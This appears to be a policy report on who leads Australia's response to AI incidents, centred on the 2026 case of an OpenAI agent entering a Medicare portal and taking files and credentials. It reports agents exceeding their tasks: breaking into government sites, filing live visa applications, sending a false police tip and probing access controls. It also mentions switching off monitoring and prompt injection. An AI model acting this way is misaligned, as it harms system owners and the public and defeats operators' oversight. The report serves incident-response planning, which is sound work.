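# Who leads and who decides when a government responds to an AI incident

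## What is an AI incident, and what must a government do when one occurs?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or creates a serious risk of it. Examples can include a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm, a criminal using a model to attack a bank, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers as well as producing text) entering a database that nobody told it to enter. Governments usually have plans for floods, epidemics and computer intrusions, with a responsible minister for each. When an AI incident occurs, officials must work out which of those plans applies, if any. Australia faced this problem in 2026. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent doing a health research task reached non-public data on the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance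 scheme.

There is still no agreement on how much has to go wrong before an event counts as an AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a working definition for misuse and malfunction that requires actual harm. A wider definition that includes serious risk probably suits a government better, since a government most needs to hear about incidents it can still stop.

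### Cyber incidents, control incidents and near misses

A cyber incident is an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. Confidentiality fails when someone reads data they should not, integrity when someone alters data or a system they should not, and availability when the people who need the system cannot use it. National definitions differ in ways that matter for AI. The US legal definition covers events that jeopardise these properties "without lawful authority", and violations of law or security policies. The definition in the Australian Government's *Australian Cyber Response Plan* (2025) covers any "unwanted or unexpected" event that could affect a network or its information, whatever the intent behind it, so it includes events with no attacker.

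The term "control incident" is newer. It is defined in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST issued this voluntary guidance in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for advanced AI.) In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or keep it under human oversight. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a laboratory would qualify, even if nobody outside the company was harmed.

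"Uninstructed" here means that nobody, whether the operator or an attacker, told the agent to do what it did. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them (known as prompt injection), the three agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. They take the same view of a model that somebody has deliberately built with a hidden backdoor.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. An agent that tries to escape its test environment, and fails only because an engineer closed the last gap that morning, would probably count. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues for collecting near misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed once in an accident. They are also the hardest events for a government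 to learn about, because there is no victim to complain and often only the developer knows what happened.

In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the trouble, while in a cyber incident, a computer system or its data is the target. A single event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA list other control incidents that need not be cyber incidents, including unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movement of physical machinery.

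A real case of this sort came to light in October 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had set a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A cyber response team would have found no vulnerability to fix, even though a model had crossed from a test into a live government process 20 times.

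The distinction also changes where responders find evidence and make repairs. After an ordinary intrusion, much of the work takes place on the victim's network. After a control incident, the victim may have little to show an investigator, because the developer holds the records of what the agent did and why. Repairing one target also doesn't fix other copies of the model, which may be running in thousands of other places.

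AI systems can also be the targets of attacks, which Raunak and Cihon put in a separate category. Their examples include stealing a model and poisoning its training data. These are familiar cyber incidents, and existing cyber plans fit them fairly well. The harder cases are those in which the AI system does the damage or helps a person do it.

### Four kinds of incident

In the first kind of incident, a model breaks into a computer system without being instructed to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases in the wider set involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal, but it withheld the organisations' names and much of the detail, partly at their request, so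 outsiders have little evidence to check that rating against.

Malicious use is different because a person directs the model to do harm. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, Associated Press, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance. In such cases, the model may do exactly what the user asks. The harm can look like any other cyberattack to the victim, who may never learn that a model was involved.

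Some incidents involve no computer breach. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" until Anthropic blocked them. If such work had gone further, officials in public health, biosecurity and the police could have helped, but network defenders would have had almost nothing to do.

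The last kind is the failure of a widely used model. Raunak and Cihon list forms it could take, including invented facts, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and breakdowns in critical infrastructure. Suppose a developer updates a model that hundreds of clinics use to summarise patient records, and the new version starts to leave out drug allergies. No intruder or malicious user is involved. Each clinic sees only a few odd errors, so only someone who can compare reports from many clinics can see the pattern.

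Sorting the four by the definitions above gives this result:

| Kind of incident | Control incident? | Cyber incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters a system uninstructed | Yes, if it crosses the operator's limits | Yes |
| A person uses a model to attack computers | No, because the user instructed it | Yes |
| A person uses a model to work on a biological weapon | No, for the same reason | No |
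| A widely used model fails | Usually not | Only if the failure affects a system or its data |

A government with only a cyber plan is therefore prepared for about half of the cases in this table. Even for those in the top row, the plan covers the target and may be of little help with the source.

### The jobs a government has

Governments do broadly the same work whatever the incident. The Australian Government divides the response to a cyber incident into technical response, consequence management, emergency management, law enforcement, regulation, communications and attribution. Grouping some of these and adding the steps before and after the response gives seven jobs.

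Somebody has to receive the report. Australia has a telephone hotline and a website for cyber incidents, and both work best when the victim notices something wrong. In a control incident, the developer may know first, and the victim may learn of it only from the developer.

Triage is the first sorting of a report by credibility, kind and urgency. The Australian plan directs officials to consider factors such as whether an incident exposes personal information, whether it disrupts services that people rely on, and whether its effects could spread to other sectors. They may also weigh anything else they think relevant. But the named factors all concern impact, and none covers whether the same model could soon do the same thing elsewhere.

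Technical response means finding, stopping and repairing the fault or intrusion. Consequence management means dealing with the effects on people, services and public confidence, for example by helping people whose identity documents have leaked. An incident can require a lot of one and little or none of the other. Engineers may fix a security flaw in an afternoon while other officials spend months dealing with its effects. In other cases, many patients may be worried even though there is no flaw to fix.

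The government must tell the public what happened, what it is doing and what people need to do. This is hard to do well during triage, because the first account of an AI incident may come from the company whose model caused it.

Enforcement includes police investigation and action by regulators. In cyber cases it can also lead to attribution, where a government publicly blames a foreign attacker and sometimes imposes sanctions. A control incident has no foreign attacker to blame, and it is hard to determine whether anyone committed an offence if nobody told the AI to do what it did.

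Learning afterwards means finding out why the incident happened and whether the response worked, then changing the plans. This depends on candour, which brings it into conflict with enforcement. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as valuable to a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Governments have partly dealt with this by giving learning and enforcement to different bodies.

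### Four kinds of public body

The lead department is the ministry accountable for coordinating the government's response to a given kind of incident. It is suited to managing the consequences and informing the public because its minister has to answer for the result. In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs has this role for cyber incidents, while departments such as health or the Treasury handle the effects in their own sectors.

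A national cyber coordinator is the senior official who coordinates the government-wide response to major cyber incidents. The role is designed for triage and consequence management, and in Australia it also includes public communication and evaluation after the incident. The Australian coordinator has no regulatory powers and does not direct other agencies' operations. The Australian Government describes this as a strength because it allows open cooperation with the victim.

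Signals intelligence agencies, such as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Britain's GCHQ and the American NSA, intercept foreign communications and usually also defend networks. They are built for technical response and may well also receive the first call about an incident. In Australia, for example, organisations go to ASD's cyber security centre for technical help.

An AI safety institute tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without enforcement powers. HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the British institute's functions as technical evaluation, foundational research and information exchange. Australia's institute does similar work. Its *AI safety science* describes monitoring frontier models (the most capable ones) and supporting government and regulators, with ASD and the national science agency,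 CSIRO, as technical partners. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, quotes an assistant minister who called the institute "a national testing capability". This work equips an institute to help with triage, by judging what a model could have done, and with learning afterwards, but running an emergency response requires different skills.

Enforcement falls mostly to police and regulators, outside these four.

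### Why an unclear lead costs time

Each body can start its own job without waiting for the others. A signals intelligence agency, for example, does not need a cabinet decision to begin tracing an intrusion. But other work is delayed because nobody starts it until someone has decided what kind of incident it is.

Suppose a developer reports that its model got into a government website and took nothing important. The technical staff find the hole closed and the damage slight, so by their own measure the incident is minor. Other officials would want to know whether the model has been on other sites, whether the developer broke the law, and whether to tell the minister before the press reports it. They will not ask, because nobody has told them about the incident. Nobody has been lazy or incompetent, but the technical staff had no duty to call the other officials together.

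Something close to this happened in the Medicare case. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found that existing processes suited malicious cyber activity but not a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider policy and regulatory implications early. The review considered the immediate cyber impact less important than what the incident revealed about preparedness. This single case is good evidence that confusion over the kind of incident delays decisions, but much weaker evidence of how much harm such a delay would do in a worse incident.

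Changing the lead partway through a response can add further delay. Under the Australian plan, the coordinating role may move to another agency if an incident turns out to belong mainly to a different portfolio, but only "subject to agreement". Reaching agreement takes meetings, and the coordinator cannot speed them up by giving orders. The Strategist's *Firebreaks for the digital age* defends the coordinator's role but acknowledges that the post has no coercive powers and that engagement with it is voluntary. It also warns that hesitation in a crisis leads to the loss of lives and livelihoods.

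Responsibility is also unclear among companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists a clearer division of responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use models as work still to be done. Any time a government spends working out who leads adds to the time lost before it learned of the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the department in early October, so more than two months passed before any public official could begin to ask who should respond.

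## Who is in charge in Australia under the existing crisis rules?

Australia has no lead department specifically for AI incidents. The *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's general crisis policy, names a lead for each listed hazard. AI is not listed, so the lead for an AI incident is whoever leads on the listed hazard it most resembles. If the incident involves a computer system, the cyber officials in the Department of Home Affairs will usually lead.

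### Three roles for each hazard

The framework is government policy rather than law, and PM&C maintains it. It applies to crises, meaning events that need an immediate federal response outside normal business. A crisis can be natural, human-induced or "technology-caused", and its effects can include damage to public trust in government. A serious AI incident could therefore qualify, although 20 stray visa applications probably would not.

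Each listed hazard has a Lead Minister and a coordinating agency. The minister oversees the response, advises the Prime Minister and the National Security Committee of Cabinet, and is the main public spokesperson. The agency leads coordination across the federal government and must keep a national plan for the hazard. Within the agency, a Lead Coordinating Senior Official does most of the practical work, which includes judging how much coordination the crisis needs, calling meetings, keeping other agencies informed and arranging advice to ministers.

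In a pandemic, for example, the lead minister is the health minister, the coordinating agency is the health department and the lead official is the Chief Medical Officer. In a radiological accident, the lead minister is the same, but the coordinating agency is the radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, and the lead official is its chief executive. A small specialist body can therefore lead the response if the hazard calls for its expertise.

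Other agencies keep their own jobs. A department whose sector suffers the effects manages them as a "sector lead agency", and a body with useful technical or intelligence skills contributes as an "enabling agency". These titles do not change the legal powers of ministers or agencies, and agencies still report to their own ministers. The lead has a duty to coordinate but gains no new power to give orders to other departments.

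The Prime Minister can choose to take over as Lead Minister. In the most extreme crises, the Prime Minister takes over by default, and the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) becomes the coordinating agency.

### The entry for cyber incidents

For a cyber incident, the Lead Minister is the Minister for Cyber Security. The coordinating agency is the National Office of Cyber Security, part of Home Affairs. The lead official is normally the National Cyber Security Coordinator, but another Home Affairs deputy secretary can fill in.

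The national plan for cyber incidents is the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan (AUSCYBERPLAN)* (2025). It sits below the framework and must align with it. Officials use the plan when an event meets the framework's definition of a cyber incident and the government decides the event needs federal coordination. Because that definition does not depend on intent, the plan also covers an AI agent that enters a database on its own initiative.

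The cyber plan yields to the plan for a different identified hazard if the cyber incident turns out to be a secondary part of that hazard. Home Affairs gives the example of a cyber incident within a broader domestic security incident, where the lead may pass to a different deputy secretary. This exception is of little use for AI. If a model entered a government website because of a fault that was also causing trouble elsewhere, officials might reasonably see the fault as the main event, but there is no AI plan to replace the cyber plan.

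### What the Coordinator and ASD each do

The Coordinator's role has a statutory basis in the Cyber Security Act 2024. The Coordinator coordinates the response, advises the minister and briefs cabinet committees. The National Office of Cyber Security supports this work with its own staff and with liaison officers on loan from other departments. The office helps only with incidents of national significance or interest, and it must notify the minister's office when it coordinates a response.

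On the technical side, ASD tracks cyber threats nationwide and leads the work of restoring damaged systems. It also co-chairs the National Cyber Security Committee with a state or territory representative. The committee oversees technical cooperation between the federal and state governments. ASD's cyber security centre can declare a national cyber security incident after consulting the committee's members.

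A large cyber incident therefore has one lead for the technical repair and another for the consequences, and the Coordinator cannot direct ASD's operations. The plan sets no deadline for ASD to brief the Coordinator and leaves the terms of the briefings to "operational protocols" that the agencies may agree on.

This is probably the weakest point in the cyber arrangements for an AI incident. If ASD hears first and its staff judge the incident technically minor, the Coordinator may hear about it late, unless the victim or another agency contacts the National Office of Cyber Security directly. The Coordinator and PM&C could also learn of an incident through the National Cyber Security Committee, on which both sit, but probably not if it looks too small to raise there.

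When a company volunteers information during a cyber incident, "limited use" rules in the law allow ASD and the Coordinator to use it only for specified cyber purposes. The rules are meant to encourage companies to speak openly. A developer that reported an AI failure with no cyber element probably could not rely on this protection.

Several other bodies have fixed roles in a cyber incident:

- The Australian Federal Police investigate cybercrime against federal departments and critical infrastructure. For other victims, the police force where the victim is located usually leads.
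- Officials elsewhere in Home Affairs administer the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which includes compulsory incident reporting and measures for government assistance in serious attacks.
- The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade handles the international side, which would matter whenever the developer is foreign.
- The agency whose system is affected is responsible for telling the public about it, although its message becomes part of a joint one if the government decides to coordinate.

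A Cyber Incident Review Board can examine a significant incident afterwards. The 2024 Act set it up for cyber security incidents, so its remit does not obviously cover other AI failures.

### When a hazard is not on the list

The Australian National Audit Office audited the framework and counted 14 hazards in the 2024 version, up from 12 in the previous one. They include space weather and incidents at offshore petroleum facilities. The last entry is for a "novel or ambiguous hazard", meaning one that nobody anticipated and no existing crisis plan can handle.

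For a hazard without an entry of its own, PM&C works with NEMA and other agencies to choose a coordinating agency, based on where the consequences mainly fall. Until they agree, NEMA leads by default and the Minister for Emergency Management is the Lead Minister. There is no national plan to follow. NEMA has much more experience with bushfires than with language models, but the default means that someone is in charge from the start.

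PM&C has more power to decide who leads than the cyber plan's requirement of agreement suggests. Under the framework, it can choose the first coordinating agency and later replace it after consulting the relevant senior officials. It can also start a federal response without a request from another department. PM&C can therefore settle a dispute over who leads quickly, if it knows about the incident and thinks it important enough to step in.

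Choosing a lead by where the consequences fall works well for many hazards but may work less well for AI, because the department whose sector is harmed may know little about the model that caused the harm. Under the 2024 framework, officials were also meant to consider which government capabilities the response would need, which could favour a body with AI expertise. In the current chapter on roles, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has dropped both considerations from the sentence that sets out the rule and extended the rule to concurrent events whose consequences converge. That extension could help if, for example, one faulty model disrupted hospitals and banks in the same week.

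The rule for unlisted hazards probably covers fewer AI incidents than it seems to, because other entries on the list apply first. If an AI agent broke into a system without being told to, or a criminal used a model to attack one, that would be a cyber incident and the Coordinator would lead. If someone used AI to work on a biological weapon, the Commonwealth Counter-Terrorism Coordinator would probably lead, or the Chief Medical Officer if people fell ill.

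A model that leaves drug allergies out of patient summaries is harder to classify. Its effects look like a public health incident, but it could also count as a cyber incident because it may damage the integrity of information in a system. NEMA would lead by default only if officials decided that neither category fitted. If officials quickly decided that one did fit, that would settle who leads, but it might also stop them from asking what else the model was doing.

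### Is there an AI entry yet?

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) reports that the National AI Plan, which the government released in December 2025, commits the country to dealing with AI incidents through the existing framework. The article warns that Australia could end up using cyber arrangements that do not suit an AI crisis, and it calls for a separate AI entry and plan.

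The commitment settles which rulebook applies. But it does not settle who leads, because the framework answers that question hazard by hazard.

The published list of hazards has no entry for AI. As of April 2026, the latest version in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's version history was 4.1. It dated from September 2025, three months before the National AI Plan came out, and made only minor administrative updates. In late November 2026, the chapter on roles still did not mention AI, the AI Safety Institute or the Office of AI.

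Adding an AI entry to the list would not require a new law. A committee of senior officials, the Crisis Arrangements Committee, reviews and updates the list every year and oversees the writing of new national plans. PM&C is also supposed to review the whole framework after a significant or novel crisis. An entry would oblige some agency to write an AI plan, train staff for it and practise it, which no agency is currently required to do.

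### The National Coordination Mechanism and the states

Whichever agency leads, senior officials can meet through the National Coordination Mechanism. One of NEMA's deputy coordinators-general convenes and chairs it. PM&C or the coordinating agency may co-chair, so the National Cyber Security Coordinator can co-chair during a cyber incident. The meetings can include federal agencies, states, companies and charities. Participants agree on what the problem is, who will deal with each part of it and what to tell the public.

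The mechanism works the same way for any hazard, which is useful when officials do not yet know what kind of incident they face. States and companies can ask for a meeting, and NEMA decides whether to hold one. NEMA could invite the developer of a faulty model, but the framework does not require companies to attend.

The mechanism reports to the National Security Committee of Cabinet, where ministers can make urgent national decisions. In principle, a warning about a serious cyber incident can go from ASD to the Coordinator and the Minister for Cyber Security, and then to the committee and the Prime Minister. Each step depends on someone deciding that the incident deserves more attention.

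Overseas crises normally go to a different group, the Inter-Departmental Emergency Task Force, which the foreign affairs department chairs. An incident that began at an American developer and caused harm in Australia could involve both groups. Their chairs would then have to agree, in consultation with PM&C, on which group was senior.

States and territories respond first to incidents within their borders. If a model failed in a state's public hospitals, that state would manage the immediate effects on patients. It could ask for federal help if its resources were running out, if it could not mobilise them in time, or if it lacked a capability the federal government had. That last condition might well apply, since few states are likely to have specialists in how frontier models behave. But Medicare is a federal scheme, so an incident on its systems is mainly a federal responsibility.

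### The new AI bodies

In November 2025, the government announced the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and is not a regulator. In its March response to a Senate committee on adopting AI, the Australian Government (2026) said that it was still setting up the institute and that AI regulation would build on existing laws. Under the framework, the institute would most naturally be an enabling agency.

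The Office of AI followed in July 2026. The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026) says the office will coordinate Australia's response to the opportunities and challenges of AI. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* describes its purpose more narrowly, as coordinating regulation. Both descriptions suggest policy work, and neither includes a duty to run an emergency response.

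An AI safety regulator may join them. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported on 10 November that the government planned to create one. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, says that frontier developers would have to assess risks and report incidents to government officials. The regulator could therefore give developers a clear place to send a warning. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that it would also be able to penalise companies. But unless the framework also changes, who leads in a crisis would still depend on the list of hazards.

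| Body | Formal role in an incident | Legal basis | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM&C | Maintains the framework; can choose or change the coordinating agency | Government policy (the framework) | Take over other ministers' statutory powers |
| NEMA | Leads by default on unlisted hazards and in the most extreme crises; convenes the National Coordination Mechanism | Government policy (the framework) | Take over other agencies' statutory powers |
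| National Cyber Security Coordinator, with the National Office of Cyber Security | Coordinates the federal response to cyber incidents | Cyber Security Act 2024 and the framework | Direct other agencies' operations or use regulatory powers |
| ASD | Leads the technical response to cyber incidents | Intelligence Services Act 2001 | Use information that companies volunteer under the limited use rules for other purposes |
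| States and territories | Respond first within their own borders | Their own laws | Activate the National Coordination Mechanism themselves |
| AI Safety Institute | None in the framework; can offer technical advice | Government decision, announced November 2025 | Enforce rules or penalise companies |
| Office of AI | None in the framework; coordinates AI policy | Government decision, announced July 2026 | Claim the lead under any listed hazard |
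| AI safety regulator (planned) | Would receive incident reports and enforce developers' duties | None yet | Act before the government sets it up |

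## What happened after an OpenAI model entered a Medicare statistics portal?

The model entered the portal on 19 June 2026, and the Australian public heard about it 97 days later. For the first 83 days the government did not know about it, because OpenAI either had not found the event or had found it and not reported it. The government then knew for 14 days before the public did.

Most of the day-by-day detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released to parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them as a timeline. The messages are good evidence of who knew what and when. The evidence about what the model did is weaker and comes mainly from OpenAI, because neither the company nor the government had released the agent's activity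 logs by early October.

### The 83 days at OpenAI

The model was experimental, for internal use, and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports, the model had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and it had trouble finding the figures.

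The model first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a federal agency that publishes health statistics, and failed. Between about 4am and 5am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, it tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the federal agency Services Australia runs, and succeeded. Some accounts, including the Prime Minister's, date the entry to Thursday 18 June, probably because it was still Thursday in the United States.

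OpenAI did not notice the entry at the time. In July, a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to review its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. By 12 August, its security team had documented the Medicare event.

The company then waited 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the organisations affected. His explanation has some merit, because a vague warning can send officials looking for the wrong thing, and a company that has just found one such event has reason to check for others.

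But OpenAI's account was still incomplete after the extra month. OpenAI said in its September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys that open other systems). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI could have sent the first notice in August if it was going to need correcting anyway.

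The wait also put the website at risk, regardless of what the model took. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government website that the website's owner did not know about, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it.

OpenAI had better contacts in Canberra than the inbox it wrote to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, who later spoke about the breach as acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, but the company's security team did.

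### From a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September (9.42am on Wednesday in San Francisco). OpenAI sent it to an address where the public can report security problems. The five-paragraph email described a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence.

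The message was written as a bug report. It said that an AI model had already been inside the portal, which was the more important news, but it went to people whose job was to check whether reported weaknesses were real. The check took them most of a week.

Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox, and began triage. The email had been there for 35 and a half hours. A daily check should catch any message within about 24 hours, so Thursday's check probably either missed the email or did not happen.

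After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the team began "initial validation" to find out whether the vulnerability existed. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Staff had also started repairs and were strengthening the system's defences. Analysts in the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre kept investigating overnight.

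That centre works around the clock, so a shortage of weekend staff does not fully explain the gap between Friday afternoon and Monday. More likely, the email looked routine. An analyst who believed that an AI agent was moving through government systems on its own initiative would presumably have raised the alarm immediately.

The team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September, five days after the email arrived. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) the same day, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. So the country's main technical responder learned of the incident from the victim, not the developer.

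The news took another four days to reach the officials who coordinate a national response. The tabled documents show that it took nine days from OpenAI's email, or until about Saturday 19 September, for these four to hear:

- the National Cyber Security Coordinator
- the National Office of Cyber Security
- the AI Safety Institute
- the Prime Minister's office

The cyber plan had no deadline requiring ASD to brief the Coordinator sooner, but Services Australia could have called the Coordinator's office itself. By the time the Coordinator heard, two agencies had known about a confirmed incident since Tuesday. PM&C later recommended that the technical agencies and the Coordinator share information more closely.

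The delay is understandable on purely technical grounds, because the portal held statistics, staff were already fixing the hole, and nobody had evidence that patient records had leaked. But the officials who might have asked why OpenAI had taken so long, or how many similar agents it was running, had not yet heard about the incident.

Services Australia could confirm the hole on its own, but only OpenAI could explain what its model had been doing. The agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days after it was offered a briefing.

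The day each responsible minister heard of the incident is harder to establish. The National Office of Cyber Security learned of it around 19 September, so it could not have notified the office of the Minister for Cyber Security before then. Gallagher could have heard earlier, because Services Australia is in her portfolio. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about five days before the public announcement.

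### How the announcement came about

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach early on 24 September, Australian time. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described it in a United Nations speech and had told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

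The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. That worry probably influenced the timing of the government's announcement. The government had asked OpenAI for details only two days earlier, and a few more days of questions would have produced a fuller account. The prime minister may also have chosen the date because a UN speech was an obvious occasion to get other countries to take notice.

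By announcing the incident early, the government made claims it could not yet fully support. Albanese said that the model "didn't accept no for an answer" and had written data to a government database. Within two days, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the website suggested the portal might have been offering the data to any visitor. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

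OpenAI's later statement makes an innocent explanation less likely for the event as a whole. The company accepted that its models had acted in ways they "were not authorised to", and it described activity involving internal files and credentials, which goes beyond reading a page of statistics. The statement still leaves doubt about the database, because OpenAI said the model wrote files, and Martin's reporting suggested these might have been chart images that the portal produced automatically.

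The dispute matters a good deal for deciding whether to prosecute, but less for deciding who should lead the response, because the Coordinator's role did not depend on proving a hack.

Albanese also announced a taskforce to review the incident, and the matter went to parliament's joint select committee on AI. The government began examining whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Home Affairs later directed agencies to take stock of their legacy systems, meaning old technology still in use.

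### Where the 97 days went

The dates allow a fairly clean division between the company's delay and the government's:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who knew during this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Nobody, until OpenAI's review found it |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to ASD | 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI; Services Australia from 11 September |
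| ASD to the Coordinator and the Prime Minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | 4 | Also ASD |
| Prime Minister's office to the public | About 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the central offices and the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI had documented the event by 12 August but may have found it somewhat earlier, so the first figure is a maximum and the second is a minimum. They add up to 83 days. Albanese's dates give 84 because he counted from 18 June.

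Albanese's main complaint was about this part of the delay. He called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and said that OpenAI took too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The complaint is fair because, even excluding the 54 days in which OpenAI may not have known about the breach, the 29 days in which it did know are about twice as long as the government's entire share of the delay.

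The government took nine days to reach its own coordinators. A law could make developers report sooner, but their reports would still have to go through the same offices. In a faster incident, that delay could be a bigger problem than late reporting by the developer. An agent that was still active, or one that had reached patient records, could have done much more in nine days than this one did.

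Staff needed some of the 14 government days to confirm the weakness, and announcing it before it was repaired would have invited others to try it. But they could have called the Coordinator privately on Friday 11 September, while they were still checking, without revealing anything to an attacker.

### What the models reached

The Medicare portal publishes figures such as spending on health services. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the government described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, and that the agent reached both public and non-public files. There was no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

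The portal was one of four government systems that OpenAI named on 28 September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported. By OpenAI's account, the models obtained the following:

| Body | What the models obtained | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate Medicare statistics | 10 September |
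| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September |

OpenAI says that its models accessed no individual records at any of the four. The government has said it believes this is true of Medicare, but as of early October nobody independent had confirmed it. The credentials are the most worrying item on the list, because a password can give access to more than the file that contains it. Still, aggregate statistics do not identify patients, and OpenAI's first email said there was no sign that the model had set up continuing access to the server.

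The four notices went out over two weeks, to two federal bodies and two state ones. Each recipient could reasonably have thought the incident was a small problem with one website, and only OpenAI had all the facts from the start.

AIHW was the last to hear of the incident, on the day of the Prime Minister's announcement, although the model had tried AIHW's systems before moving on to Medicare. OpenAI said the activity there fell below its disclosure thresholds because what the models retrieved seemed consistent with public access. It did not explain those thresholds further. It also said that its agents had separately tried and failed to get past AIHW's access controls. Those attempts look like near misses, and possibly control incidents, but a threshold based on what an agent obtained will tend to exclude them.

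There may have been earlier attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, said groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed AIHW and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. It remains unclear whether the activity was connected to the Medicare entry.

The number of Australian sites involved also grew after the announcement. By the committee hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state government websites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a company notice about a sixth. Officials who planned their response around the single website in the first email would have underestimated the scope of the incident.

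### OpenAI's apology and its evidence to parliament

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the 28 September statement that named the four bodies. It called the event "a new kind of cyber incident" and said it should have handled its response better. It had intended to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but now accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, took this as an admission that OpenAI had bungled its response.

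OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund. It also set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk and expected it to finish its work by the end of the year. OpenAI said it wanted to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to this kind of behaviour by AI systems.

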